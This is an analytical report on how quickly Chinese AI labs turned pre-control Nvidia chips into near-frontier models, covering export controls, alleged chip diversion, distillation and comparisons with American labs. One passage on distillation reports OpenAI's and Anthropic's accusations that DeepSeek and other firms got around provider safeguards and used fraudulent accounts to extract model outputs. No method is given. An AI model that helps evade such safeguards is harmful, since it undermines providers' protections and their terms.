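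Tencent began training its next big model, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, in November 2023, according to a footnote in *Hunyuan-Large* (2024). The company has used the model in its own products since February 2024, which leaves about three months for training, post-training and testing. It had announced its H800 cluster about seven months before training began, a gap more than twice as long as those three months.

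The trillion-parameter model may have been close to the frontier, in which case Tencent's near-frontier lag would be at most eleven months. But Tencent didn't release the model for download, so its quality is harder to check. The table instead uses Hunyuan-Large, which Tencent released for download in November 2024. It has 389 billion parameters and uses 52 billion for each token. Tencent reported that it performed about as well as Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters and came out that July.

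That makes Hunyuan-Large the weakest of the three near-frontier candidates. In 01.AI's tests, the large Llama scored slightly higher than GPT-4o on science questions (53.0% against 51.9%), but it was eight points behind in mathematics and more than 20 points behind on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests from users. So a model as good as Llama was near the frontier on some tests but not others.

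A shortage of chips doesn't explain why Hunyuan-Large took until November 2024. Tencent trained it on 7 trillion tokens, which took 2.2 × 10^24 operations by the usual rule, or 3.5 × 10^24 by a more detailed formula in Tencent's paper. At V3's utilisation, 5,000 H800s could have done this in two to three weeks. Omdia estimated that Tencent bought ten times that many H100-class chips.

The preparation needed very little computing either. To choose the model's size, Tencent trained a series of small models that used up to a billion parameters per token, on up to 100 billion tokens. The trials suggested using about 58 billion parameters per token and 5.6 trillion tokens, and Tencent settled on 52 billion and 7 trillion. A single server with eight H800s could have run the largest trial in about four days. Deciding what to try next is the slow part, and more chips can't speed that up much.

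### Alibaba and Baidu

Alibaba had the shortest near-frontier lag of the three, though only by a month or two. It published its first *Qwen Technical Report* in September 2023. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen scored 66.7% on MMLU in 01.AI's tests, a little below GPT-3.5, which put Alibaba at about the same stage as 01.AI and Baichuan at the time.

A year later it released Qwen2.5, which Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, described that December. The Yi-Lightning report compares the version with 72 billion parameters with other models, and since 01.AI was a competitor, it had no obvious reason to flatter Alibaba:

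| Test | Qwen2.5-72B | Yi-Lightning | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 49.1 | 50.9 | 51.9 | 57.8 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 82.7 | 76.4 | 76.0 | 74.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 86.0 | 83.5 | 90.5 | 88.3 |
| Difficult user requests (Arena-Hard) | 90.5 | 91.8 | 92.9 | 85.6 |

Qwen2.5 was within five points of GPT-4o on every test in the table except mathematics, where it was nearly seven points ahead. Its weak spot was science, where DeepSeek-V3 later scored about ten points higher than Qwen2.5 in DeepSeek's own evaluation. DeepSeek released its model a few months after Alibaba and 01.AI released theirs, but it was clearly better, at least in science. A single figure for how long companies took to get near the frontier doesn't show that difference.

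Alibaba also rented its H800s to customers and supplied chips to 01.AI. Its engineers designed a data-centre network specifically for training large language models and presented a paper on it at a networking conference in 2024. *On Topology's Role in ML Training Performance* (2026) cites that paper.

Baidu had been training language models for longer than most of its rivals. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) lists Baidu's ERNIE 3.0, from 2021, as trained on 384 V100s, the Nvidia chips that came before the A100. By 2022 Baidu had a version with 260 billion parameters, which Zeng and colleagues call the largest Chinese language model. Because Baidu had the people, the text and the software before the H800 existed, its first-model lag is not very meaningful.

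Baidu presented ERNIE 4.0 in October 2023 and claimed that it was as good as OpenAI's technology. If that was true, Baidu had the shortest near-frontier lag of any Chinese company, at no more than seven months from the first H800s. In May 2024, Lee told Rai that no Chinese chatbot had been good enough until then, but he was launching a competing product that day. Baidu's near-frontier lag stays "unclear" because both Baidu and Lee had products to promote, and neither claim can replace a test.

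### ByteDance and the work of keeping 10,000 chips busy

ByteDance bought more chips than any other Chinese company, but its timeline is the hardest to establish. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that by September 2023 ByteDance had a cluster for language models with more than 10,000 Ampere GPUs, the Nvidia generation that includes the A100 and A800. At that point it was still building its large clusters of Hopper chips, the generation of the H100 and H800, five months after Tencent had announced one.

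The paper doesn't name the model that ByteDance trained on the cluster, so there is no release date for measuring how fast the company was. It gives much more detail about what a company has to learn before it can use that many chips at once.

Jiang and colleagues compared their software, MegaScale, with Megatron-LM, a widely used open system, by training a model of GPT-3's size on 12,288 GPUs. Megatron-LM achieved 41.2% utilisation and would have needed 2.37 days to train on 300 billion tokens. MegaScale achieved 55.2% and would have needed 1.75 days. To match that speed with Megatron-LM, ByteDance would have needed more than 4,000 extra chips, even if the extra chips had worked as efficiently as the first 12,288.

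In a smaller test on 256 GPUs, the improvements raised utilisation from 47.7% to 65.3%. The largest gain, 6.2 percentage points, came from sending data between chips while they were calculating. Another 5.6 points came from changing the model so that chips did more of the work in parallel and compared each token with fewer earlier tokens.

ByteDance then used the system to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters on several trillion tokens. The run used more than 10,000 GPUs for several weeks and restarted more than 100 times. ByteDance's software found and fixed over 90% of the faults automatically. Diagnosing a fault took less than ten minutes on average, and recovering the lost progress then took up to 15 minutes.

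At 25 minutes each, 100 restarts took less than two days in total. They would have taken almost 17 days if engineers had needed four hours for each one. Starting a job could also be slow, because the standard software took more than 17 minutes just to set up communication among 2,048 GPUs. ByteDance reduced the setup time to under five seconds, which also saved time whenever engineers wanted to test a small change.

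Some of the problems appeared only on a large cluster. About 0.5% of the machines were noticeably slower than the rest, which had to wait for them. In other runs, training slowed from week to week although no chip was getting slower. The engineers eventually traced part of this to routine memory clean-up, which paused different machines at different moments. A company that has just installed 10,000 chips will lose weeks to problems it could have ignored with 500, unless its engineers have seen them before.

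### What made some companies faster?

The near-frontier lags of Alibaba, 01.AI and Tencent overlap too much to rank the three companies with confidence. Each range is seven months wide because nobody knows when the chips arrived, and the midpoints are only two months apart. The papers give some idea of what sped up or slowed down individual teams.

Software made the clearest difference, and it helped small companies as well as ByteDance. 01.AI's chips used to wait several minutes each time the system saved a copy of the model, and the company cut that to between three and five seconds. It reported that its cluster then spent more than 99% of its time on useful work. ByteDance's figure was over 90%. On a two-month run, the difference between 90% and 99% is about five days.

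The networks connecting servers mattered more as models grew. Tencent's H800 servers could each exchange 3,200 gigabits per second, as much as DeepSeek's H800 servers. High-Flyer's A100 servers, which it had designed for small models, could each exchange 200. But any company with the money could buy good network equipment, so it probably explains less of the difference between companies than experience does.

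Experience is harder to measure. 01.AI had more than 100 employees by November 2023, and Lee recruited former colleagues from American companies and Chinese researchers working abroad. The Tsinghua team behind GLM-130B had students in leading roles and needed help from another university group to fix its software. Both teams produced a model, but the Tsinghua team first spent about four months on failed trials. 01.AI also benefited from working a year later, after Meta had published Llama.

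Companies kept learning from each other. Yi-Lightning uses the small experts that DeepSeek described in January 2024, but 01.AI found that making them too small slowed training, so it settled on a moderate size. DeepSeek's description probably saved 01.AI a good deal of research, so a company's lag depends partly on what its competitors publish.

Large companies also spread their chips over many projects. ByteDance's clusters normally ran many jobs at once, including recommendation and computer vision models, and the company built separate clusters for language models. Baichuan, a much smaller company, also shared its GPUs among several users and tasks. This often left some servers idle, so it wrote software that could add or remove servers during a training run. 01.AI did something similar across several cloud providers.

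Tencent had perhaps 50,000 H800s but wasn't visibly faster than 01.AI, which had to borrow money to buy its chips. This may be because Tencent's language model team had to compete with its advertising business for chips.

### A year from first model to near-frontier model

Four Chinese companies each took about a year to get from their first model to their first near-frontier one, even though they differed enormously in size and in how many chips they owned. 01.AI took 11 months, Alibaba 12, DeepSeek 13 and Tencent 14.

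One explanation is that a team needs about a year of practice, in which it trains one or two intermediate models, finds out what went wrong and collects better text. More chips help only a little with that. Yi-Large and DeepSeek-V2 both came out in May 2024, about halfway between their companies' first models and near-frontier ones. The training runs themselves took little time, which fits this explanation well.

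Alternatively, all four may have caught up in the autumn of 2024 because of developments elsewhere. By then Meta had published a detailed account of how it trained Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek had published its designs. The standard to match had also changed fairly little, since GPT-4o was only moderately better than GPT-4 had been a year earlier. If this explanation is right, a company that started six months later might have caught up at almost the same time, making its lag about six months shorter.

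Both are probably true to some extent, but data from four companies that all started in the same year can't show how much each one matters. Data from Zhipu, which started a year earlier, might have helped, but the date of its first near-frontier model is unclear.

### The chips that produced nothing

These lags all come from companies that succeeded. A company that bought 2,000 H800s and never finished a good model had no reason to write a paper about it, so it isn't in the table. The typical buyer was surely slower than the companies listed, and some buyers never produced a model.

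The table also leaves out models released after the end of 2024. Nvidia announced the H800 in March 2023, so the table can't show a lag much longer than 21 months. A company that took 30 months would count as having no near-frontier model. The upper limit of about 20 months is therefore partly a result of the cut-off date.

We can roughly estimate how much is missing. The final training runs for Yi-34B, Baichuan 2, the September 2023 Hunyuan, Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-V3 took about 7.6 × 10^24 operations in total. China's A800s and H800s had the combined arithmetic speed of about 155,000 H100s. At 35% utilisation, they could have done all of those runs in less than two days. Even if experiments, failed runs and all the other published models needed ten times as much computing, the whole stockpile could have done that work in less than three weeks.

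Companies put most of the chips to use answering users' questions, recommending videos and serving cloud customers. But roughly half of Nvidia's Chinese sales in 2023 went to buyers other than the four large internet companies, and apart from a few start-ups, hardly any of those buyers have published anything about what they did with their chips. For a government deciding on a sale, 11 to 20 months is a reasonable guess at how soon the best Chinese companies could use the chips to get close to the frontier, but a poor guess for a buyer picked at random.

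## Did the stockpiled chips really do the work?

The lags so far are based on the assumption that each company trained its model on chips it bought legally before October 2023. This is very probably true of DeepSeek-V3's final training run, but less certain for the experiments before it. Several of the other companies never said which chips they used.

Other sources of help could explain some of the results. Chinese companies may have imported chips after the bans, rented computing power abroad, or used the weaker H20 chips that Nvidia sold them later. They may also have trained on answers written by American models.

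### How many chips did DeepSeek have?

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20. They work at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. CSIS gives the firm's full breakdown, which adds High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s:

| Chip | Estimated number | Could Nvidia legally sell it to China? | Arithmetic speed, in H100s |
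|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Until August 2022 | 3,200 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 | 10,000 |
| H100 | 10,000 | Never | 10,000 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Yes, when SemiAnalysis made its estimate | 4,300 |

The H20 is so slow at arithmetic that 30,000 of them equal fewer than 5,000 H100s, based on Epoch AI's estimate that the roughly one million H20s sold in 2024 equalled about 144,000 H100s. Measured by arithmetic speed, pre-control chips made up 48% of DeepSeek's total, H100s 36% and H20s 16%.

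The estimate is hard to check, because it relies on anonymous industry sources and every number in it is a multiple of 10,000. By its own account, DeepSeek connected only 2,048 chips to a network built for 16,384, and a company with 20,000 H800s and H100s would presumably have connected more. Patel and colleagues say the chips are in several places and High-Flyer uses some of them for trading, which would partly explain the gap. But DeepSeek may have had fewer chips than they thought.

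Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't contradict what DeepSeek says about V3. Ten thousand H800s are almost five times as many as the training run used.

A House committee made the estimate sound more damning. In April 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) said that DeepSeek "was reportedly developed using over 60,000 Nvidia chips", and that the company may have got them by circumventing export controls. The committee took its number from SemiAnalysis, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lawmakers demand answers from Nvidia over suspected GPU diversions to China*. But 50,000 of those 60,000 chips were of types that Nvidia had at some point been allowed to sell to China. The press release also counts every chip DeepSeek could use as one it used to develop its models.

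### Did DeepSeek use H100s?

In June 2025, a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s, but would not say whether the company had evaded the export controls. Three other sources said DeepSeek had obtained H100s after the ban, but far fewer than the 50,000 that the head of another AI company had claimed on television in January. Nvidia said its review indicated that DeepSeek had used "lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100". DeepSeek did not respond to questions about its chips, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, which carries the Reuters story in full.

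These statements conflict less than they seem to. The official described access, which could include renting chips abroad. The three sources described chips DeepSeek owned, and Nvidia described chips the company used. DeepSeek could have owned a few thousand H100s, rented more, and still trained V3 on H800s. A later Reuters story, published by CTV News, blurred the difference between these accounts by attributing both the "large volumes" and the purchases after the ban to US officials.

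Nvidia later confirmed that the H800s used for R1 had arrived before the restrictions took effect, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. Nvidia would be in trouble if they had arrived later, so its word isn't enough by itself. The House Select Committee on the CCP had strong reason to look for H100s in the records it obtained from Nvidia, yet in its January 2026 letter it still described V3 as trained on H800s. The letter is useful evidence, although its figure for the training run matches DeepSeek's own report and may come from it.

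Some banned chips did reach China. In December 2025, US prosecutors announced a case over exports, or attempted exports, of at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026) describes a March 2026 indictment that alleged the diversion of $2.5 billion worth of servers. Neither case shows that DeepSeek received any of this hardware.

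The most direct connection comes from Singapore, which charged three men with fraud in February 2025. NDTV reports that local media linked the case to shipments to DeepSeek. The House committee also asked Nvidia about its large sales in Singapore. Nvidia answered that the sales figures show where customers are billed, and that the chips went to places such as the United States and Taiwan, not China.

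If DeepSeek did get a large batch of H100s, it probably did so after October 2023. According to reporting that CSIS cites, there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while the A800 and H800 were on sale, because these legal chips were nearly as good.

### What V3's design can prove

The technical argument for believing DeepSeek is that V3's training methods make the most sense on chips with slow links. CSIS credits this argument to the industry analyst Ben Thompson. A lab with H100s would have had less reason to work so hard to reduce the data its chips exchange.

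The numbers in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* fit the H800, so DeepSeek was evidently planning around that chip. DeepSeek calculated from the H800's link speeds that each token could reach an average of 3.2 experts per server without extra delay. The H100's NVLink is 2.25 times as fast, so the same calculation would have given about 7.

Most of V3's methods would also have saved time or memory on H100s, which weakens the argument from its design. The best evidence is that DeepSeek avoided splitting individual layers between the chips in a server, a technique that works much better with fast NVLink. But software written for H800s can also run on H100s, and a company with both would sensibly design for the slower chip. V3's design is strong evidence that DeepSeek had a lot of H800s, but it can't prove that the cluster contained only H800s.

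The published training time doesn't settle the question either, because an H100 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H800, so 2,048 H100s would have taken about as long. It does show that DeepSeek didn't need a much larger hidden cluster. Anyone can count the published model's parameters, but not the tokens it was trained on. Even if DeepSeek had secretly used twice as many tokens, the run would have taken about 108 days on the same 2,048 chips, which was still possible in the time available.

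CSIS points out that DeepSeek had a motive to lie about its chips, because admitting to having H100s would mean confessing to something illegal under US law. But DeepSeek's papers already mentioned H800 clusters in January 2024, so any cover story would have had to start a year before the company became well known in the West.

Some Chinese media reported that DeepSeek trained R1 on H100s, but DeepSeek later said that it had used 512 H800s. Patel and colleagues had suspected that the first version of the R1 paper left out how much computing R1 took because the amount would show that DeepSeek had more chips than it wanted to admit. The figure DeepSeek eventually published was only 147,000 GPU-hours. Either the suspicion was wrong or the figure leaves out a lot of work, and it doesn't seem to include failed experiments, for instance.

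### Chips that helped in other ways

None of this evidence shows much about which chips DeepSeek used outside the final runs. Its researchers could have tested ideas or generated data on H100s, then trained V3 on H800s and described that run truthfully.

H100s could have helped a lot. Ten thousand of them running for six months would supply about 44 million GPU-hours, nearly 16 times the official total for V3. DeepSeek's V3 cluster could have supplied only about 21 million in the fourteen months between the end of H800 sales and the model's release. Patel and colleagues report that latent attention, one of the main parts of V3's design, took a team several months and a good deal of GPU time. If H100s did much of that work, V3 was partly a product of banned chips.

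Serving users also takes chips away from research. DeepSeek reported running the finished V3 on H800s, but H20s are good at serving models because they have more memory than H100s and can read it faster. Each H20 used this way may free an H800 for training.

H20s are much less likely to have trained V3. *The H20 Problem*, by the Washington think tank IFP, groups the H800 and H20 together as the chips used for most of the training of V3 and R1, but DeepSeek's papers mention only H800s for the main runs. To match the peak speed of 2,048 H800s, DeepSeek would have needed about 14,000 H20s. That is possible if it really had 30,000, but it would have had little reason to use them while it had H800s.

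### Renting computing power abroad

A Chinese company can legally use banned chips in a data centre in another country, with a few exceptions, such as companies on a US trade blacklist. The chips never enter China, so there is no import to stop and no delivery date to measure a lag from.

The known examples of Chinese labs using chips outside China are too recent to explain the models of 2024. An April 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP cites press accounts that Alibaba was training its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asia, and a report that ByteDance was using a cloud company to deploy about 36,000 Nvidia B200s in Malaysia. A B200 has about 2.3 times the peak speed of an H100, so ByteDance's chips would match roughly 82,000 H100s in peak speed. That is more than half the combined speed of all the A800s and H800s that Nvidia legally sold to China.

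The evidence is thinner for DeepSeek. In June 2025, half a year after V3 came out, the official who spoke to Reuters said the company "is seeking to access" data centres in Southeast Asia, which suggests it may not yet have succeeded.

Alibaba and Tencent are harder to judge, because both have cloud businesses and neither has said where it trained its 2024 models. Both also had plenty of chips in China at the time, so they had less need to train abroad than they did later, when those chips were out of date.

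### Training on the answers of American models

A lab can save time by asking a stronger model many questions and training its own model to give similar answers. This is called distillation, and companies such as OpenAI forbid it in their terms of use. If DeepSeek did this, some of the performance credited to its stockpiled Nvidia chips came from American research.

DeepSeek admits to a mild version of this. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company pre-trained V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it didn't include such answers deliberately.

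OpenAI has made a more serious accusation, telling the House Select Committee on the CCP that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning. It also said that R1's reasoning and phrasing resembled those of OpenAI's models. Patel and colleagues also thought that some of DeepSeek's data came from OpenAI. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges with its models. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with DeepSeek, but unlike outsiders, they can see how customers use their models.

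Distillation on this scale could not have replaced pre-training. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the text DeepSeek used for V3. But it could have made a big difference to post-training. DeepSeek needed only 800,000 examples to teach smaller models to reason, and 16 million is twenty times that. Anthropic's total covers three companies, and the committee's report doesn't give the number of exchanges that took place before R1.

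V3's pre-training text ends in July 2024, and OpenAI didn't announce o1, its first reasoning model, until that September. V3 therefore can't have picked up o1's answers from the web during pre-training. If DeepSeek copied o1, it did so in post-training.

The experimental R1-Zero is evidence that DeepSeek could do without such copying. The model learned to reason through trial and error, and DeepSeek says it used no worked examples. But it started from the pre-trained V3, whose training data included a lot of worked mathematics and some answers from OpenAI's older models. Distillation probably helped DeepSeek somewhat with R1, and much less with V3.

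### How the lag would change

The rival explanations don't all push V3's lag of 14 to 21 months in the same direction:

| If this is true | Effect on V3's lag |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek trained V3 on H100s that arrived after October 2023 | Under 14 months |
| It trained V3 on H20s | Probably 8 months or less |
| It trained V3 on rented chips abroad | Probably shorter, counting from the start of the rental |
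| It used other chips for experiments or for serving users | No change, but H800s alone would have taken longer |
| It trained on answers from American models | No change, but DeepSeek would have taken longer without them |

The H20 figure assumes that most arrived from May 2024 onwards. Patel and colleagues wrote at the end of January 2025 that Nvidia had made more than a million H20s in the previous nine months.

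The last two rows matter most because they describe the most likely kinds of help. They suggest that 14 to 21 months is too short an estimate for a company with only its H800s and its own data. A company that can also use other chips and American models might well match DeepSeek's pace.

The lag estimates for Alibaba and Tencent could also be wrong even if neither company used banned chips, because both owned A100s. If Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on those, its lag was at least 25 months rather than 11 to 18, because Nvidia had to stop selling A100s to China in August 2022.

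### How strong is each case?

The evidence is best where a company named its chips and outsiders can check the dates:

| Model | Pre-control chips | Evidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-130B | A100 | Very strong | The team finished before any ban and gave the date it got the chips |
| Baichuan 2 | A800 | Strong | Baichuan named the chip while it was still on sale |
| DeepSeek LLM | A100 | Strong | DeepSeek's paper on its A100 cluster lists the model, though H800s may have helped |
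| DeepSeek-V3 and R1, final training | H800 | Strong | DeepSeek's papers, Nvidia's statements and V3's design all agree |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1, earlier experiments | A100 and H800 | Mixed | DeepSeek used both, but may also have used H100s |
| Qwen2.5, Hunyuan-Large and ERNIE 4.0 | H800 | Moderate | The companies had H800s, but the link to these models is an inference |
| Yi-Lightning | H800 | Weak | 01.AI reportedly used H100s as well |

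The assumption gets much weaker for models developed after 2024. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was using several thousand Nvidia Blackwell chips to build its next major model. The US had never allowed Nvidia to sell those chips to China. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, a senior Trump administration official confirmed to Reuters two months later that DeepSeek was using Blackwell chips. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of which chips it had used. If it does, its next paper will be less reliable evidence about its hardware than the V3 report was.

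## How did the delays and the results compare with American labs?

DeepSeek, Alibaba, 01.AI and Tencent took between 11 and 21 months to get from H800s to a model close to the best at the time. At least one American company, Elon Musk's xAI, was clearly faster. It released Grok 3 less than ten months after it started building the cluster that trained it. The lags at other American labs could be anything from a few months to more than two years, so they don't show that Chinese labs were unusually slow. Chinese models came out some months after American ones of similar quality, and the largest American training runs were far bigger.

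### From A100s and H100s to American models

American companies seldom publish delivery dates either, and they faced no export ban that would help narrow down when their chips arrived. The longest possible lag starts when Nvidia first sold the chip. A100 servers were on sale by August 2020, and the H100 had not yet shipped in late August 2022. The shortest possible lag starts on the latest date by which the lab must have had its chips working.

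| Model | Chip | Release | Shortest possible lag (months) | Longest possible lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | A100 (inferred) | March 2023 | About 10 | 31 |
| Inflection-2 | H100 | November 2023 | 5 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | H100 | July 2024 | 3 | 22 |
| Grok 3 | H100 | February 2025 | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3, for comparison | H800 | December 2024 | 14 | 21 |

OpenAI has never named the chips it used to train GPT-4, but it reported that the model finished training in August 2022, before the H100 shipped. Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1 × 10^25 operations. On 20,000 A100s at 40% utilisation, that would have taken about 97 days, so OpenAI probably had its chips running by May 2022. After training ended, OpenAI spent seven months testing and adjusting the model. DeepSeek released V3 only five months after the latest text in its training data, and those five months probably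 included most of the training run.

Inflection, a Californian start-up, said it trained Inflection-2 on 5,000 H100s. It had been using H100s since at least June 2023, when it took part in a public speed test on 3,584 of them. The closest Chinese equivalent is 01.AI, which released Yi-34B in the same month as Inflection-2, at most eight months after the first H800s. Neither start-up had a near-frontier model yet. Inflection-2 was somewhat better than Yi-34B, but Inflection itself said it was still behind GPT-4, which was then eight months old.

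Meta released its first Llama 3 models in April 2024, at most 19 months after the H100 went on sale. The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which was close to GPT-4o on several tests, followed in July. Meta therefore took three months to get from a first model to a near-frontier one, compared with about a year for Chinese companies, but it had already trained two generations of Llama on older chips and was training the large model when it released the small ones.

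The xAI case has the clearest dates. In early September 2024, Musk announced that Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis, was running, 122 days after work on it began. Grok 3 came out on 17 February 2025, five and a half months after the announcement and nine and a half months after work began. According to Epoch AI, Colossus could have repeated GPT-3's two-week training run in under two hours.

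xAI and DeepSeek spent their time very differently. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took 3.5 × 10^26 operations, which 100,000 H100s could do in about 117 days at 35% utilisation. That is between 40% and 70% of xAI's lag, whereas V3's 54-day run was at most 13% of DeepSeek's. xAI could afford to use more computation and had already trained earlier versions of Grok elsewhere. DeepSeek spent months reducing the computation it needed.

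The export ban also makes the Chinese lags look longer. DeepSeek could not legally buy H800s after October 2023, so any model it trained on them and released in December 2024 had a lag of at least fourteen months. Without the ban, it might have trained V3 on chips that arrived in the summer of 2024 and released it on the same day, with a lag of about six months.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes how labs once rented small amounts of computing, then had to buy tens of thousands of chips, and now need new data centres before they can grow much further. The normal time between planning a model and releasing it may therefore be longer for American labs than it was in 2022, even if their researchers work just as fast.

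### How close was V3 to the American models?

V3 beat both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on most of DeepSeek's own tests, although Claude was ahead on four of the six below. The scores come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. Llama 3.1 405B is included because it is the natural comparison for V3's training costs.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Llama 3.1 405B |
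|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 75.9 | 72.6 | 78.0 | 73.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 59.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 | 51.1 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 90.2 | 74.6 | 78.3 | 73.8 |
| Programming contests (LiveCodeBench) | 40.5 | 33.4 | 36.3 | 28.4 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 42.0 | 38.8 | 50.8 | 24.5 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 24.9 | 38.2 | 28.4 | 17.1 |

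V3 clearly beat this version of GPT-4o, which came out seven months earlier, and roughly matched this version of Claude, which came out two months earlier. V3's best results were in mathematics and programming contests, where a computer can check the answers. Using R1 in V3's post-training probably helped most on these tests.

SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* gives GPT-4o a slight lead over V3. It scores each model relative to the best result on each of four tests and averages the scores, which puts GPT-4o at 95.5 and V3 at 94.1. A different choice of tests can easily reverse a difference that small. Both comparisons also leave out o1, which was well ahead of V3 in science.

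### Why did Llama 3.1 need eleven times as many GPU-hours?

DeepSeek reported 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours for V3, and Meta reported 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B. People often cite this difference as evidence that DeepSeek found a much faster way to train. The arithmetic points to something simpler:

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 30.84 million | 2.788 million | 11.1 |
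| Parameters used for each token | 405 billion | 37 billion | 10.9 |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion | 1.05 |
| Operations, by the usual rule | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 11.5 |
| Average speed per chip in pre-training (trillion operations per second) | 341 | 343 | 1.0 |

The chips did useful arithmetic at almost the same speed in both runs. Nearly all the difference in GPU-hours comes from the number of parameters used for each token. Llama is a dense model, so it uses all its parameters for every token.

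DeepSeek needed 8-bit arithmetic and its overlapping transfers to reach that speed. Without the savings from 8-bit arithmetic, V3 could have needed up to twice as many GPU-hours, and the ratio would have been between about 6 and 11.

Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, checked V3's training compute against standard formulas for language models. The formulas gave 2.9 × 10^24 operations and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the reported numbers, and Press concluded that V3 follows the usual scaling laws. The conclusion is right, but the close match is partly luck, because Press assumed that most of the training used passages of about 32,000 tokens. DeepSeek used passages that long only after pre-training.

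It is harder to explain how V3 beat Llama with so much less computation. An ordinary model with 37 billion parameters would have been much worse. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) estimates that a mixture-of-experts design reduces the computation needed for a given quality about sevenfold, based on an older Google model, the Switch Transformer. The paper treats the elevenfold difference between V3 and Llama as a less reliable guide because the two models differ in many other ways.

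DeepSeek's early comparison of its mixture-of-experts design with its dense 67-billion-parameter model suggests a smaller saving of about 3.5 times. That comparison is probably more relevant because the same company trained both models.

The later date helped too. A widely used estimate is that better methods halve the computation needed for a given result about every eight months. V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1, which would be worth a factor of about 1.5. Together with a sevenfold saving from mixture of experts, that makes 10.8, almost the whole difference. With DeepSeek's 3.5 it makes only about 5.4, which leaves a factor of two for better training text, post-training and everything else. (Mixture of experts is itself one of the better methods, so multiplying the two numbers counts some of the progress twice.)

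Meta could also have chosen a sparser model. It used a dense design partly because dense models are more stable to train, and with 16,000 H100s it could still finish the run in about 80 days. Much of the gap in GPU-hours between the two companies therefore comes from Meta's choice of a dense design, which was practical because it had plenty of chips.

Better methods don't make chips unnecessary, either. Sanderson and colleagues tested several techniques on very small models. The techniques that help at any size gave a combined saving of up to 3.5 times, while those designed for large models made the smallest models worse. They classed mixture of experts among the techniques that help mainly in large runs. DeepSeek could develop the idea on small models, but it needed a cluster of about 2,000 H800s to get the full benefit.

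### How many months behind were Chinese models?

From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models were on average seven months behind American ones, according to Epoch AI. The gap ranged from four to fourteen months. Epoch AI measures the gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. On that scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

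Epoch AI calculates the gap for each day and averages the results. It takes the score of the best Chinese model released by that day and works out how long it had been since the best American model last had the same score or a lower one, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap peaked at fourteen months just before May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

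The gap measured this way grows every day until a better Chinese model comes out. At the beginning of December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the gap was at least seven and a half months. It would have been shorter just after a strong Chinese release in the summer, so headlines written in the week of a launch usually understate it.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for the March 2025 update of V3 runs from 132.4 to 138.3, about six points. The best American models were gaining about 1.5 points a month at the time, so six points equals about four months of progress, as much as the smallest gap in the series. Release dates also don't account for the time labs spend on testing. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 seven months before releasing it.

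The estimates from 2026 mostly compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. The gap between open and closed models is similar to the gap between Chinese and American models, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed.

| What the estimate compares | Period | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, general ability | 2023–2025 | 7 on average |
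| DeepSeek V4 and American models, nine tests | Spring 2026 | About 8 |
| Open and closed models, general ability | January–May 2026 | 4 on average |
| Open and closed models, cyberattack skills | Mid-2026 | 4–7 |
| Open and closed models, cyberattack skills | October 2026 | 6–7 |

The eight-month figure for DeepSeek V4 comes from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Two of its nine tests used questions that had never been public, so labs could not have prepared for them. The four-month estimate for general ability is from Epoch AI. The first cyber estimate is from Britain's AI Security Institute. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The latest estimate is from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, in which the best open model was GLM-5.3 from Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

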